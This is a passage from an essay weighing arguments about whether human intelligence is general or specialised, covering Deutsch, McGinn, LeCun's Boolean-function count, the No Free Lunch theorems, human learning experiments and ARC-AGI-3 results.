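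Deutsch tries to close this gap with what he calls the jump to universality. A small improvement to a system designed for a limited purpose sometimes makes it cover everything of its kind. Roman numerals become unmanageable for large numbers, but ten digits and a rule about their position can express any whole number. Calculating machines became universal computers in a similar way, and Deutsch thinks that human thought has made the same jump and can produce any explanation. For computers, Turing defined what the machine had to cover and proved that one machine covers all of it. Nobody has defined the set of all possible explanations, so no similar proof can be given for human thought.

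### Cognitive closure, mysteries and chimpanzees

The philosopher Colin McGinn defended the opposite view in his 1989 article "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?" He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot.

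McGinn thought that people cannot understand the explanation of consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain produces consciousness. He argued that introspection reveals our experiences but not the brain. The senses show us the brain, but only as an object in space, and we can explain everything we observe about such an object without mentioning experience. He saw no other way to discover the property, so he concluded that we cannot grasp it.

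McGinn directly answered the charge of believing in magic by insisting that the link between brain and mind is entirely natural and that the mystery comes from the limits of our own minds. Similarly, a dog can't understand why the tide comes in, but the tide is still natural.

When Patel asked about claims that consciousness or the existence of the universe can never be explained, Deutsch replied that they are bad explanations, since one could say the same about anything. He said that anyone who calls something impossible has to explain why, as mathematicians have done by proving that some propositions are undecidable. Even if the laws of physics contained a function that no algorithm could evaluate, physicists could still write it as f(x) and study its properties, though they couldn't make all the predictions they wanted. He also admitted that his view is philosophical and that no experiment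 could prove it wrong.

It's a fair demand, but McGinn had tried to meet it. The weakness in his argument is its assumption that what we can perceive and introspect limits the concepts our theories can use. Physicists now work with curved spacetime and quantum states, which nobody has perceived. McGinn thought that scientists reach such concepts by analogy with things they do perceive. That may be true, but he had no way of showing that analogy can't also give us the concepts we need to explain consciousness.

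The linguist Noam Chomsky has distinguished since the 1970s between problems, which people have some idea how to approach, and mysteries, which may lie permanently beyond them. He argues that children can learn a language from rather little evidence because they are born with a mind that favours certain kinds of grammar, and that such a mind will be poor at learning other kinds of language. He expects the same of whatever capacity people use to do science. He often mentions rats, which can learn many mazes but not one that requires turning right at every prime-numbered fork. If Chomsky is right that what enables people to learn so much also restricts them, human understanding probably has limits somewhere. But we can't conclude that a question is a mystery because nobody yet knows how to approach it. Nobody had much idea how to approach heredity in 1800, and scientists later worked out how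 to study it.

The comparison Deutsch has attacked most often comes from the astronomer Martin Rees, who says that a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory and that some of reality may likewise be "beyond the capacity of our brains", as quoted in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* Deutsch replies in his book that if we lack only speed and memory, we can make up for it with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper, and that if we lack anything else, the argument appeals to the supernatural. The Scientific American article sides with Rees, arguing that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. It adds that most physicists use quantum mechanics because it works, not because it makes sense to them, and that very few share Deutsch's confidence in the many-worlds interpretation, in which every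 possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some universe.

Physicists have not agreed on an explanation of quantum theory after about a century. That is only weak evidence of a limit on human understanding, because they may yet agree. The point about natural selection is also weaker than it seems, because we didn't evolve to discover quantum theory either, and we discovered it. Rees claims only that there *could* be things we can't understand, and nothing Deutsch says rules that out.

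Deutsch could object that chimpanzees are the wrong comparison, since they don't explain anything and people do. Patel tested this with the example of a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle without having seen another animal do so. If a cat can have a limited amount of creativity, people might have a larger but still limited amount. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for coping with unfamiliar surroundings, that no creativity is involved, and that a cat can't tell a story. He may be right about cats, but someone who thinks human intelligence is specialised could also describe human inventiveness as the product of a very sophisticated evolved program. Deutsch would need a test that distinguishes creativity from such a program.

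### Adults who struggle with basic tasks

If every person is a universal explainer, then people who find simple paperwork difficult could in principle come to understand quantum computing. Patel put this to Deutsch, citing the National Adult Literacy Survey, which placed 21 to 24 per cent of Americans in its lowest level. Patel said these people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip.

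Deutsch said that brain damage would prevent some people from learning, but that a problem affecting 24 per cent of the population is "definitely not hardware". He compared these adults to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. Deutsch's own relatives, who had to emigrate to a very alien place, quickly learned languages they had never expected or wanted to speak. In his view, people who can't read a driving licence in effect belong to a different culture, and could learn the ways of this one if their circumstances gave them reason to.

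Patel thought it simpler to suppose that they have less cognitive ability. He pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, almost as highly as one person's scores on two different days, and that skull size correlates with IQ at about 0.3. Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere, and that twins might resemble each other because adults respond in similar ways to some trait that nobody has thought to measure, for instance one the twins have between the ages of three and a half and four and a half.

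The survey is weaker evidence than Patel made it sound. According to its official 1993 report, many people in the lowest level *could* total a deposit slip, and about a quarter of the group were immigrants who may still have been learning English. That fits Deutsch's account quite well. His treatment of the twins is much less convincing. An unknown trait with an unknown effect could explain away any result, so this explanation doesn't seem to meet his own standard that good explanations are hard to vary.

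But even if Patel is right about the twins, it wouldn't refute Deutsch. IQ correlations concern how people differ under present conditions, not what the lowest scorer could understand after forty years of excellent teaching. A slow learner might eventually understand just as much as a fast one. For the same reason, Deutsch's claim is of very little use for predicting what any actual person will learn in one lifetime.

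His remaining reply is that memory and speed can be added. Patel doubted that this would be easy to do to a human brain. A deeper problem is that the reply turns "people can understand anything" into a claim about what people could become. An adult can understand algebra that she couldn't have understood at four, even if someone had explained it to her. Similarly, if an explanation needs a thousand times the memory of any present brain, some future person might understand it, but Rees would still be right about people today.

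## Do mathematical arguments show that human intelligence is specialised?

In December 2025, LeCun replied to Hassabis with a calculation to support his own claim that people are specialised. A visual task, such as deciding whether there is a cat in view, turns signals from the eye into a yes or a no. LeCun compared the number of possible tasks of this kind with the number a brain could ever perform, and found that a brain could perform only a tiny fraction of them.

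### LeCun's count

A Boolean function is a rule that turns a list of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. Two inputs can occur in four combinations: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A function has to give an answer for each of them, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible functions. One says yes only to 11, another says yes to everything except 00, and so on. In general, *n* inputs have 2ⁿ combinations and 2^(2ⁿ) functions, a number that grows extremely fast:

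| Inputs | Combinations | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 2^32, or about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2^1,024, or about 10^308 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 | 2^(2^1,000,000) |

The last row applies to LeCun's argument, because about a million nerve fibres lead out of each eye and he treats each one as either on or off. In an earlier spoken version, in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, he gave the number of functions as 2^1,000,000. That is only the number of combinations of on and off fibres, so the slip made his case look much weaker than it is.

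He assumed the brain has 10^14 synapses and that each takes 32 bits to describe, or 3.2 × 10^15 bits in all. Those bits can be set in 2^(3.2 × 10^15) ways, and each setting makes the brain compute at most one function of the signals from the eye. Learning doesn't add functions to the total, because it only moves the brain from one setting to another.

Better figures would hardly change the result, although real nerve fibres aren't simply on or off and nobody knows how many bits a synapse holds. Storing an arbitrary function of *n* inputs takes 2ⁿ bits, one for each combination of inputs. LeCun's figure for the brain's memory is enough for 51 inputs. A brain with a million times as much memory could handle 71, still far short of a million. Allowing errors doesn't help much either. A brain that was allowed to get one combination in ten wrong would still need more than half as many bits as one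 that had to get them all right.

### What the count rules out

If any Boolean function counts as a task, LeCun's argument proves that no brain can perform every visual task, but the same is true of any machine that anyone will ever build. If this limit makes people "ridiculously specialized", as LeCun put it, then those machines are too. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If each of them stored one bit, they could hold an arbitrary Boolean function of 265 inputs, but a black-and-white picture of 17 by 17 pixels has 289.

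The count is also of very little use for comparing people with other systems, because it measures only memory. By LeCun's method, a fruit fly's brain, with about 50 million synapses, could store an arbitrary function of 30 inputs, and a human brain could store one of 51. LeCun's figure for the human brain comes to 400 terabytes, which would fit on twenty large hard drives. Forty such drives would score higher than a person, even though they can't do anything by themselves.

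Nearly all of the functions that a brain can't compute are also patternless. The counting argument about Kolmogorov complexity applies to them as it does to coin tosses, so almost none has a description much shorter than its full list of answers. LeCun accepts this. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview in the journal *Dædalus*, he says that any measure of complexity will classify almost everything as random. It seems odd to count a mind's inability to learn such a function as a shortcoming, since there is nothing to learn except the individual answers, and there are too many of them for anyone to write down as a test.

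LeCun has a better argument, about patterns that people cannot notice. He told AI Podcast Clips that we describe a gas by a few numbers, such as its pressure and temperature, and treat the motion of its molecules as heat. He said that motion might have strong structure that we "are just not wired to perceive".

Something like this is certainly possible. Suppose that a lamp lights up whenever an odd number of a particular thousand nerve fibres are active. It takes about 20,000 bits to say which thousand, so a brain has plenty of room for the rule. But a person who watched the million fibres flicker would almost certainly never discover it. A computer could, by treating each observation as an equation and solving about a million equations together. This is a simple pattern that a machine can learn and an unaided person can't, which is the kind of example LeCun needs. The count contributes nothing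 to it, because the count only excludes functions that are too long to store. (People did, of course, invent the method that the computer would use.)

### The No Free Lunch theorem

LeCun's other mathematical argument is that the No Free Lunch theorems rule out a completely general intelligence. David Wolpert introduced the first of these theorems in the 1990s. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, summarises them as showing that all algorithms perform equally well if every problem is equally likely. This is easy to prove for a small case.

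In a guessing game, three closed boxes stand in a row, each holding a black ball (B) or a white one (W). A player opens the first two and guesses the colour of the ball in the third. One player, the matcher, always guesses the same colour as the second ball, and the other, the contrarian, always guesses the opposite colour.

| Balls | Matcher | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| BBB | right | wrong |
| BBW | wrong | right |
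| BWB | wrong | right |
| BWW | right | wrong |
| WBB | right | wrong |
| WBW | wrong | right |
| WWB | wrong | right |
| WWW | right | wrong |

Each player is right four times out of eight, and no other strategy can do better or worse. The eight arrangements form four pairs, such as BBB and BBW, that differ only in the third ball. A player sees the same two balls in both arrangements of a pair and so makes the same guess, which is right for exactly one of them. The proof works the same way for a million boxes and a player of any intelligence. It applies only to boxes that the player hasn't opened, since anyone can remember what was in the others.

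A similar theorem applies to search. Wolpert compares two programs that look for the lowest point of a landscape, one by going downhill and the other by going uphill. Over all possible landscapes, the downhill program loses as often as it wins.

LeCun takes the theorems to mean that any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. Goldfeder and colleagues use them to dismiss any definition of general intelligence that covers everything computable. But the theorems depend on giving all problems equal weight, which is a very strange assumption. In the box game, it makes the third ball a coin toss, whatever the first two were. Even a player who had seen a million black balls in a row would have no reason to expect another. All strategies are equally good under this assumption because experience doesn't help, so the theorems don't show how strategies compare when it does.

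Chollet made the related point that our universe is a specialised environment because it has particular laws of physics, so the tasks that arise in it are not an even sample of all possible tasks. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the passage at length.

A sharper version of the search theorem specifies when the result applies. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all methods perform equally on a finite set of problems only if the problems are equally likely and shuffling any one of them always gives another in the set. For example, suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of three boxes. Any order of opening them finds the prize after two boxes on average. If the prize is never in the third box, the set no longer includes every shuffle, and opening that box first is a mistake. Igel and Toussaint think the problems people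 meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition. Photographs don't satisfy it, because shuffling a photograph's pixels produces static rather than another photograph.

This isn't enough to show that people are general. Wolpert warns that an uneven distribution of problems doesn't by itself favour any particular method. If the only arrangements that occurred were BWB and WBW, the world would be perfectly regular, but the matcher would be wrong every time. A method's success depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. To learn anything from experience, people must start with some assumptions about the world, and they will learn well only where those assumptions are roughly true.

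An AI that chooses among many algorithms is still subject to the No Free Lunch theorem, although Yampolskiy thinks otherwise. Wolpert's chapter explains why, using the example of two scientists with the same list of learning methods. The first tests each method on data it hasn't seen and adopts the one that predicts best. The second runs the same tests and adopts the *worst*. Each scientist follows a fixed rule that leads from data to predictions, so each counts as a single learning method, and over all possible problems they do equally well. Almost any real scientist would choose the first approach. Wolpert agrees that this must reflect some assumption about the world, but he says that nobody has stated it precisely.

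### Why physics favours simple functions

Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick have tried to explain which assumptions work in our universe. They asked why neural networks can recognise images with so few adjustable numbers when there are so many possible functions. They concluded, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that physics favours certain exceptionally simple patterns. Two of the reasons they give are locality, meaning that things mostly affect what is next to them, and symmetry, meaning that the same laws hold in different places.

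These properties greatly reduce the amount of description needed. For example, there are 2^1,000,000 possible black-and-white pictures of a thousand by a thousand pixels. An arbitrary rule for scoring them, such as by how likely they are to occur, would need a separate number for each picture. If the score is instead a sum of contributions from single pixels and from pairs of neighbours, about three million numbers are enough, because there are a million pixels and about two million neighbouring pairs. If the rule is also the same all over the picture, it needs only three numbers: one for a pixel, one for a horizontal pair and one for a vertical pair. A rule for real photographs would need more than three, but the same properties reduce the number in the same general way.

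Yampolskiy takes this work as evidence that people and neural networks are good in the same limited domains. One could equally say that the domain is the physical world, and that a learner suited to it has most of the generality anyone could want. Both readings rest on the same mathematics, but they differ on whether tasks that rarely arise in the physical world should count towards general intelligence.

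But simple laws can still produce things that are hard to learn. A good cipher is a short program running on an ordinary physical computer, and its output looks like noise to people and neural networks. So Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick give a reason to expect that a learner with the right assumptions will do well on many natural tasks, but no reason to expect that people can learn every task with a simple physical cause.

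### Chess and the charge of circularity

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a non-mathematical argument, that calling humans general is circular. The claim might mean that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as plan, walk, reason and recognise objects, or that people can specialise in any given task, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. They argue that both versions define generality by what humans do and then present humans as the perfect example of it.

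The charge is fair against someone who says "any task" but is thinking only of tasks that humans already do well. It is less fair against the first claim, because planning a journey and recognising a face are different tasks whatever species does them, and an animal or machine that could do only one would be less general than a person. If "any" is taken literally, the second claim is false rather than circular, as the lamp and the thousand fibres show.

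Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, who they say is good at chess only by human standards, because a program that plays far better isn't particularly hard to write. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says more bluntly that if we had general intelligence, a $30 gadget couldn't beat us at chess.

This shows that people are not the best possible chess players, and that our standards are a poor guide to how well a task can be done. It doesn't show that people lack general intelligence, unless a general intelligence has to be the best at everything. A decathlete loses to a specialist in almost every event but is still the better all-round athlete. The $30 gadget can't learn draughts or cook dinner. Chess also fits poorly with Goldfeder and colleagues' view that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. People didn't evolve to play chess, yet a child can learn the rules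 in an afternoon and beat most beginners within a year or so.

According to The Decoder, Hassabis cited human inventions including chess and the 747 in reply. The 747 is the better example. People naturally invent games that people can play, so the existence of chess may partly reflect human limits. Nobody chose the laws of physics, and an aircraft flies only if its engineers have understood them well enough.

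Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that we still wouldn't notice the inventions we are unable to make. They write that people feel general "because we can't perceive our blind spots, not because we lack them". This is plausible but incomplete, because people have discovered many of their blind spots. For example, nobody can sense radio waves, but physicists predicted them from equations and then built devices to send and detect them.

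### A different goal for AI

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to give up artificial general intelligence as a goal. They ask that any definition of the goal be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and find that the popular ones fail. For example, they reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because no finite system can do well in all computable environments.

Goldfeder and colleagues support this by arguing that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks will have almost none for each. This argument is separate from the No Free Lunch theorem, although they present it as a restatement, because the theorem holds even for a system with unlimited energy. It also assumes that tasks have little in common. Someone who learns arithmetic can use it in cooking, carpentry and astronomy without learning it again for each. Goldfeder and colleagues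 acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but they note that it can also do harm when the tasks need the same limited space in a network. Which effect is larger will depend on the tasks.

Their replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They propose to measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This has an advantage over a fixed list of tests, which a system may have practised.

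But the new goal doesn't obviously meet their own conditions. They leave "useful" undefined, which makes the second half of the definition hard to assess. The first half requires one system to be able to outdo people at everything people do, which is more than most definitions of artificial general intelligence require. That requirement is also hard to reconcile with their slogan that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. Perhaps they would accept a collection of specialists with some way of producing new ones on demand, but that would be general in roughly the sense Hassabis means.

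### Yampolskiy's definition of a general agent

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reaches a similar conclusion by defining an agent as general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Humans are therefore not general if some machine or animal can learn even one thing that no human can.

He suggests several skills that people may be unable to learn. Programs can estimate what a speaker's face looks like from a recording of the voice, recover a password from the sound of typing, and predict someone's sex, age and smoking status from a photograph of the retina. He adds that people can't learn to speak animal "languages". But he doesn't report that anyone had tried hard to teach people these skills, and the fact that nobody has a skill is weak evidence that nobody could acquire it. He also proposes a better test, which estimates how fast a person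 could work through the material needed to learn a task and counts the task as unlearnable if 120 years would not be enough.

Even if one of the examples holds up, the definition is too demanding to be very useful. Legg proved that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, but another predictor with that sequence built in predicts it correctly from the start. So no computable agent can learn everything that every other agent can, and the definition excludes all machines as well as all people. Yampolskiy sometimes says "efficiently learnable" instead, but the same problem remains, because the sequence that a fast predictor fails on is itself quick to generate.

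His choice of definition also leads him to some surprising conclusions. One is that artificial general intelligence and superintelligence are the same thing, since anything general in his sense can already do whatever any other mind can. Another is that the AI of 2020, if combined into one system, would outperform any individual person on average across all possible problems. But if that average weights all problems equally, the No Free Lunch theorem implies that the two would perform equally well on whatever they hadn't already seen.

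### Generality as a matter of degree

Many of these difficulties disappear if generality comes in degrees. Yampolskiy allows for agents that are general within a limited domain, and he quotes Chollet as saying that general intelligence is a spectrum. LeCun also seems to accept degrees of generality. He told AI Podcast Clips that people are "only slightly more general than" something, but the interviewer interrupted before he could say what.

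Chollet thinks the human mind is like the human body, which is general in a limited sense but also extremely specialised. People can swim across lakes and climb mountains, although their bodies evolved for neither, but an unprotected person would die almost anywhere beyond Earth. Goldfeder and colleagues call "general in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms, but ordinary English uses "general" in this way. For example, people call a shop a general store even though it doesn't sell aircraft.

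Some definitions therefore take human breadth as the standard. Goldfeder and colleagues reject one from 2025 by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires an AI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They consider it inconsistent, because it uses "general" for something human, and unnecessarily narrow. The first complaint is about vocabulary. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun himself says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain, which is what many people mean by artificial general intelligence. The second complaint is stronger, because an AI that only imitated people would miss useful tasks that people can't do. But the definition sets only a minimum, so it doesn't stop anyone from building a system that exceeds it.

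A standard based on human breadth still has to specify whether it means the breadth of one person or of people collectively. No single well-educated adult can perform heart surgery, interpret between Hungarian and Korean, and design a jet engine, though some people can do each. An AI could match any single adult and still fall far short of what people can do collectively.

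## Which tasks can people learn, and which can they not?

What people can learn is an empirical question, so psychologists have tested it by giving people unfamiliar tasks. People who do badly may learn that kind of task slowly, have narrower talents than they seem to, or be unable to learn it with any amount of practice. Experiments rarely establish the last of these, since someone who fails for half an hour might succeed after a year.

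### A video game in disguise

People pick up most new video games within minutes. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied how much of this speed comes from what players already know about the world. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and reaches a door. Then they made versions that looked or behaved differently but had the same underlying structure and shortest solution. For each version, they recruited a new group of 120 people online, who had up to 30 minutes to play and were not told the goal.

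| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures in the empty space disguise platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (ice cream for spikes, fire for ladders) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures fill the space, and no two platforms or ladders match | 7.6 | 14.8 |
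| Decoy blocks hide the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues about objects are missing | 20 | 40 |

Turning gravity sideways or reversing the arrow keys raised the time less, to about three minutes. In the original game nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but when both were plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players did.

In the version of the game without visual clues, people moved almost at random. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could solve the game only by memorising it. If the 20-minute average leaves out the people who quit, it understates the difficulty.

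This is strong evidence that people learn ordinary games quickly because they start with the right assumptions, such as that a distinct shape is worth investigating and that things which look alike behave alike. But it is evidence only about speed, since the players who persisted did finish, whereas the learning programs of 2018 couldn't finish a game of this size. On a much smaller game, a program that sought out novelty needed about four million moves whether or not the pictures made sense, while people needed about 3,000 moves with sensible pictures and 6,500 without them. People's advantage over the program therefore didn't come only from recognising ladders and monsters, although they could still rely on normal gravity and controls.

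Assumptions can also stop people from exploring. In another small game, 30 players saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and walked straight to her. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. But anyone who had been told about the hidden rewards could have found them.

### Concepts with long definitions

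In a 2000 paper, the psychologist Jacob Feldman looked for a more abstract kind of built-in preference. *Bridging Psychology and Mathematics* (Sigman, 2004) explains the idea with eight objects, each big or small, red or yellow, and a circle or a triangle. Any group of these objects is a category. Defining "the circles" takes only one property, while defining "the small circles and the big yellow objects" takes four.

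Some categories are much harder to learn. One consists of the big yellow triangle, the small red triangle, the small yellow circle and the big red circle. Its shortest definition using only "and", "or" and "not" mentions properties ten times. Feldman measured a category's complexity by this length. He showed people which objects belonged to a category and which didn't, and later tested whether they could tell the two kinds apart. Across 41 types of category, people had more difficulty when the shortest definition was longer.

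Feldman concluded, in a sentence Sigman quotes, that the difficulty reflects "intrinsic mathematical complexity" and not a bias peculiar to humans. If so, the concepts people find hard would be hard for any mind. But the length of a definition depends on the language, as it does with Kolmogorov complexity. The four objects above are those with an odd number of the properties big, red and round. In a language with a word for "an odd number of", the category has a short definition, and a computer can check it as easily as any other. Feldman's result therefore suggests something about people, namely that they think in something like "and", "or" and "not".

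The experiment measured how easily people learn a category without help. It doesn't show that they can't learn the hard ones, because anyone can count three properties once someone explains the rule. The lamp that lights up when an odd number of a thousand nerve fibres are active follows the same kind of rule, but a person who knew the rule would still need a recording of the fibres and plenty of time to count.

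### The longest route and the fourth dimension

Chollet gives several examples of tasks he thinks the human intellect is poorly adapted to, including a variation on the travelling salesman problem. Given a small number of points on a flat map, people find a round trip close to the shortest possible, and the time they take grows roughly in line with the number of points. But Chollet reports that when people look for the *longest* round trip, they do worse than a very simple rule, which is to always go next to the farthest unvisited point.

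Suppose four towns lie along a straight road at miles 0, 1, 9 and 10. Following the rule from mile 0 takes you to mile 10, then back to 1, then to 9 and home again. That is 36 miles, the longest possible round trip, while the shortest is 20. On a flat map the shortest route never crosses itself, so people can see roughly what a good short route looks like, but long routes cross themselves many times and look much alike.

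This is good evidence that human talent for finding routes is uneven, and Chollet is probably right that the talent depends on vision and a long history of navigating. But this unevenness doesn't limit what people can learn. The simple rule fits in one sentence, and a person who has heard it can apply it with a ruler and do exactly as well as the rule does.

Another of Chollet's examples is multiplying ten-digit numbers, which needs more working memory than people have. A schoolchild can do it with pencil and paper. Even without paper, the limit is somewhat flexible. Competitors in mental arithmetic multiply eight-digit numbers in their heads, and Yampolskiy mentions that people have used special techniques to memorise 100,000 digits of π. Chollet accepts that outside aids and cooperation make people more general, but he regards the gain as incremental and far short of universality.

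He also says that people are excellent at navigation and packing puzzles in two dimensions, much worse in three, and "effectively unable to handle 4D and higher". Two studies from about a decade earlier suggest that this is too strong. In 2008, Tyson Aflalo and Michael Graziano had people practise moving through a computer-generated maze with four spatial dimensions, where a corridor could turn at right angles to all three of the usual directions. After practice, people could follow a winding corridor to its end and point accurately back towards the start, which was out of sight. This required them to take account of their movements in all four dimensions.

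In 2009, Michael Ambinder, Ranxiao Frances Wang and colleagues used virtual reality to show people lines in four-dimensional space and asked them to judge lengths and angles. A line that extends 3 units in ordinary space and 4 units in the fourth dimension is 5 units long, but someone who ignored the fourth dimension would call it 3. The participants took the fourth dimension into account in their judgements, although they had little practice and received no feedback.

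These results are evidence against an absolute limit at three dimensions, but they don't show that people can become good at four-dimensional tasks. Pointing back along a corridor is much simpler than solving a four-dimensional packing puzzle, and some people may have kept track of the extra direction without picturing it. That would still be learning, but it would fit Chollet's view that human spatial intuition is built for fewer dimensions.

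### The scrambled optic nerve

LeCun has proposed a harsher test, a thought experiment that Yampolskiy quotes. A surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that permanently connects each of the nerve's million fibres to a randomly chosen place on the other side of the cut. No information is lost, and a computer given the list of connections could reconstruct the picture. But LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people do.

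LeCun's reason is that connections in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, are mostly local. A cell there can detect an edge because it receives signals from neighbouring points in the image. After the operation, signals from the points along one edge would arrive all over the visual cortex, and no cell would receive enough of them to detect the edge. Yampolskiy presents seeing after the operation as a task that no human could learn, but LeCun claims only that vision would be of lower quality.

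Nobody has performed this operation on a person, but Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has done something similar with ferrets, which are born so early in development that their nerve fibres can still grow to new destinations. On one side of the brain, the group removed the usual destinations of fibres from the eyes, and cut off the input from the ears to the relay that normally passes sound to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes grew into that relay, so the auditory cortex received signals about light.

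In a 2000 paper, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur described how a small number of these animals behaved. The experimenters had trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a reward when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light, placing the lights where the ferrets would see them with the normal half of the brain. When the experimenters then showed a light that the ferrets could see only through the rewired pathway, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. They could also distinguish striped patterns through the rewired pathway, but not stripes as fine as those they could detect through the normal one.

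This is impressive evidence of flexibility, because the auditory cortex did not evolve to see. It is relevant to breadth because it suggests that much of the cortex can learn from whatever signals reach it. But it doesn't test LeCun's claim, because the rerouted signals kept their spatial order, which LeCun's device would destroy. Sur's group had already found a map of the visual field in the rewired auditory cortex, with neighbouring cells responding to neighbouring places. The rewired ferrets' weaker eyesight fits LeCun's view slightly better than the opposite view, although the surgery itself may have caused it.

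Sensory substitution, in which blind people receive images through another sense, has the same gap. In 1969, Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues connected a camera to 400 vibrating points on the back of a chair, and blind people learned to recognise objects by feeling the pattern. Those who moved the camera themselves came to perceive the objects in front of them instead of on their backs. A later device, the vOICe, turns a picture into sound by scanning it from left to right, using higher notes for higher points and louder notes for brighter ones. Ella Striem-Amit and colleagues reported in 2012 that some adults blind from birth could use it to score better on an eye test than the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness.

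No human ancestor could see with their ears, so this is a good example of people learning something far outside their evolutionary history. But here too, neighbouring points in the picture are mapped to neighbouring points on the skin or to similar notes.

The order of the fibres could in principle be recovered. In natural scenes, neighbouring points usually have similar brightness, so fibres that tend to carry similar signals probably began side by side. In 2007, Nicolas Le Roux, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote a program that used this clue to work out roughly where a thousand shuffled pixels belonged, after seeing only about a thousand pictures. An infant would see far more than that, but its brain would also have to bring together signals that arrive centimetres apart, in a cortex where most connections are much shorter.

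LeCun is therefore probably right, although none of these experiments shows it. But his example is more about a limit of the visual system than of the mind. A child with a scrambled optic nerve could learn algebra by ear, as blind children do, and might grow up to design a device to reverse the scrambling.

### ARC-AGI-3 and tests made for people

Chollet also helped design a test of how people and machines learn unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games, each with several levels. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and rely only on what the foundation regards as basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, that things fall and that some things pursue goals.

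The foundation invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, where 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. A successful attempt typically took about eight minutes. People quickly worked out rules and goals they had never met before, which shows that they can learn a broad range of tasks.

Players still drew on things they already knew. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), Liu, Warrier and colleagues recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the 25 public games. In 37 of 144 successful runs, the player drew an analogy with something outside the game. One player thought an object was a pipe that would transport them, as in the Mario games, but dropped the idea when it didn't work. Language models drew such analogies about as often, in 26 of 119 successful runs. People were more likely than the models to describe a rule loosely, for example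 by saying that an enemy "follows" them without working out the exact delay. Liu and colleagues collected only successful human runs, so their figures can't show why people failed.

Machines caught up quickly. A score depends on how many levels the machine completes and how many moves it needs compared with a fairly efficient human player. A machine that takes ten times as many moves as that player on a level gets 1 per cent for that level. At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7 per cent with a harness (the software that connects a model to the game) that let it keep notes, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its hidden reasoning from move to move.

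ARC Prize also reported that the model needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) notes that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so this figure needs some caution. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (TecStudio, 2026) reported that a newer OpenAI model was the first to score 100 per cent, and that ARC Prize had confirmed the result.

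The foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all its levels. Many games had six or more successful players, but a game counts as solvable even if most players fail it, and no single person has to be able to solve every game.

More importantly, the foundation chose the games so that this figure would be 100 per cent. If designers invent a thousand games and keep only those that people have solved, people will have solved every game in the final test, whether they can learn a hundred of the thousand or 999. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many games people cannot learn. Chollet had made the same point about intelligence tests, which leave out tasks that nobody can do because including them would be pointless. The designers are also unlikely to think of games whose rules no person could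 grasp, because they are people themselves.

Finding the limits of human learning would require different games, though none of this is a fault in a test meant to measure how far machines fall short of people. A computer could generate rules without regard to what people find natural, and researchers could keep those that some program learns from a reasonable amount of experience. People would then try these games, with teaching, notebooks and months of practice for any they failed at first.

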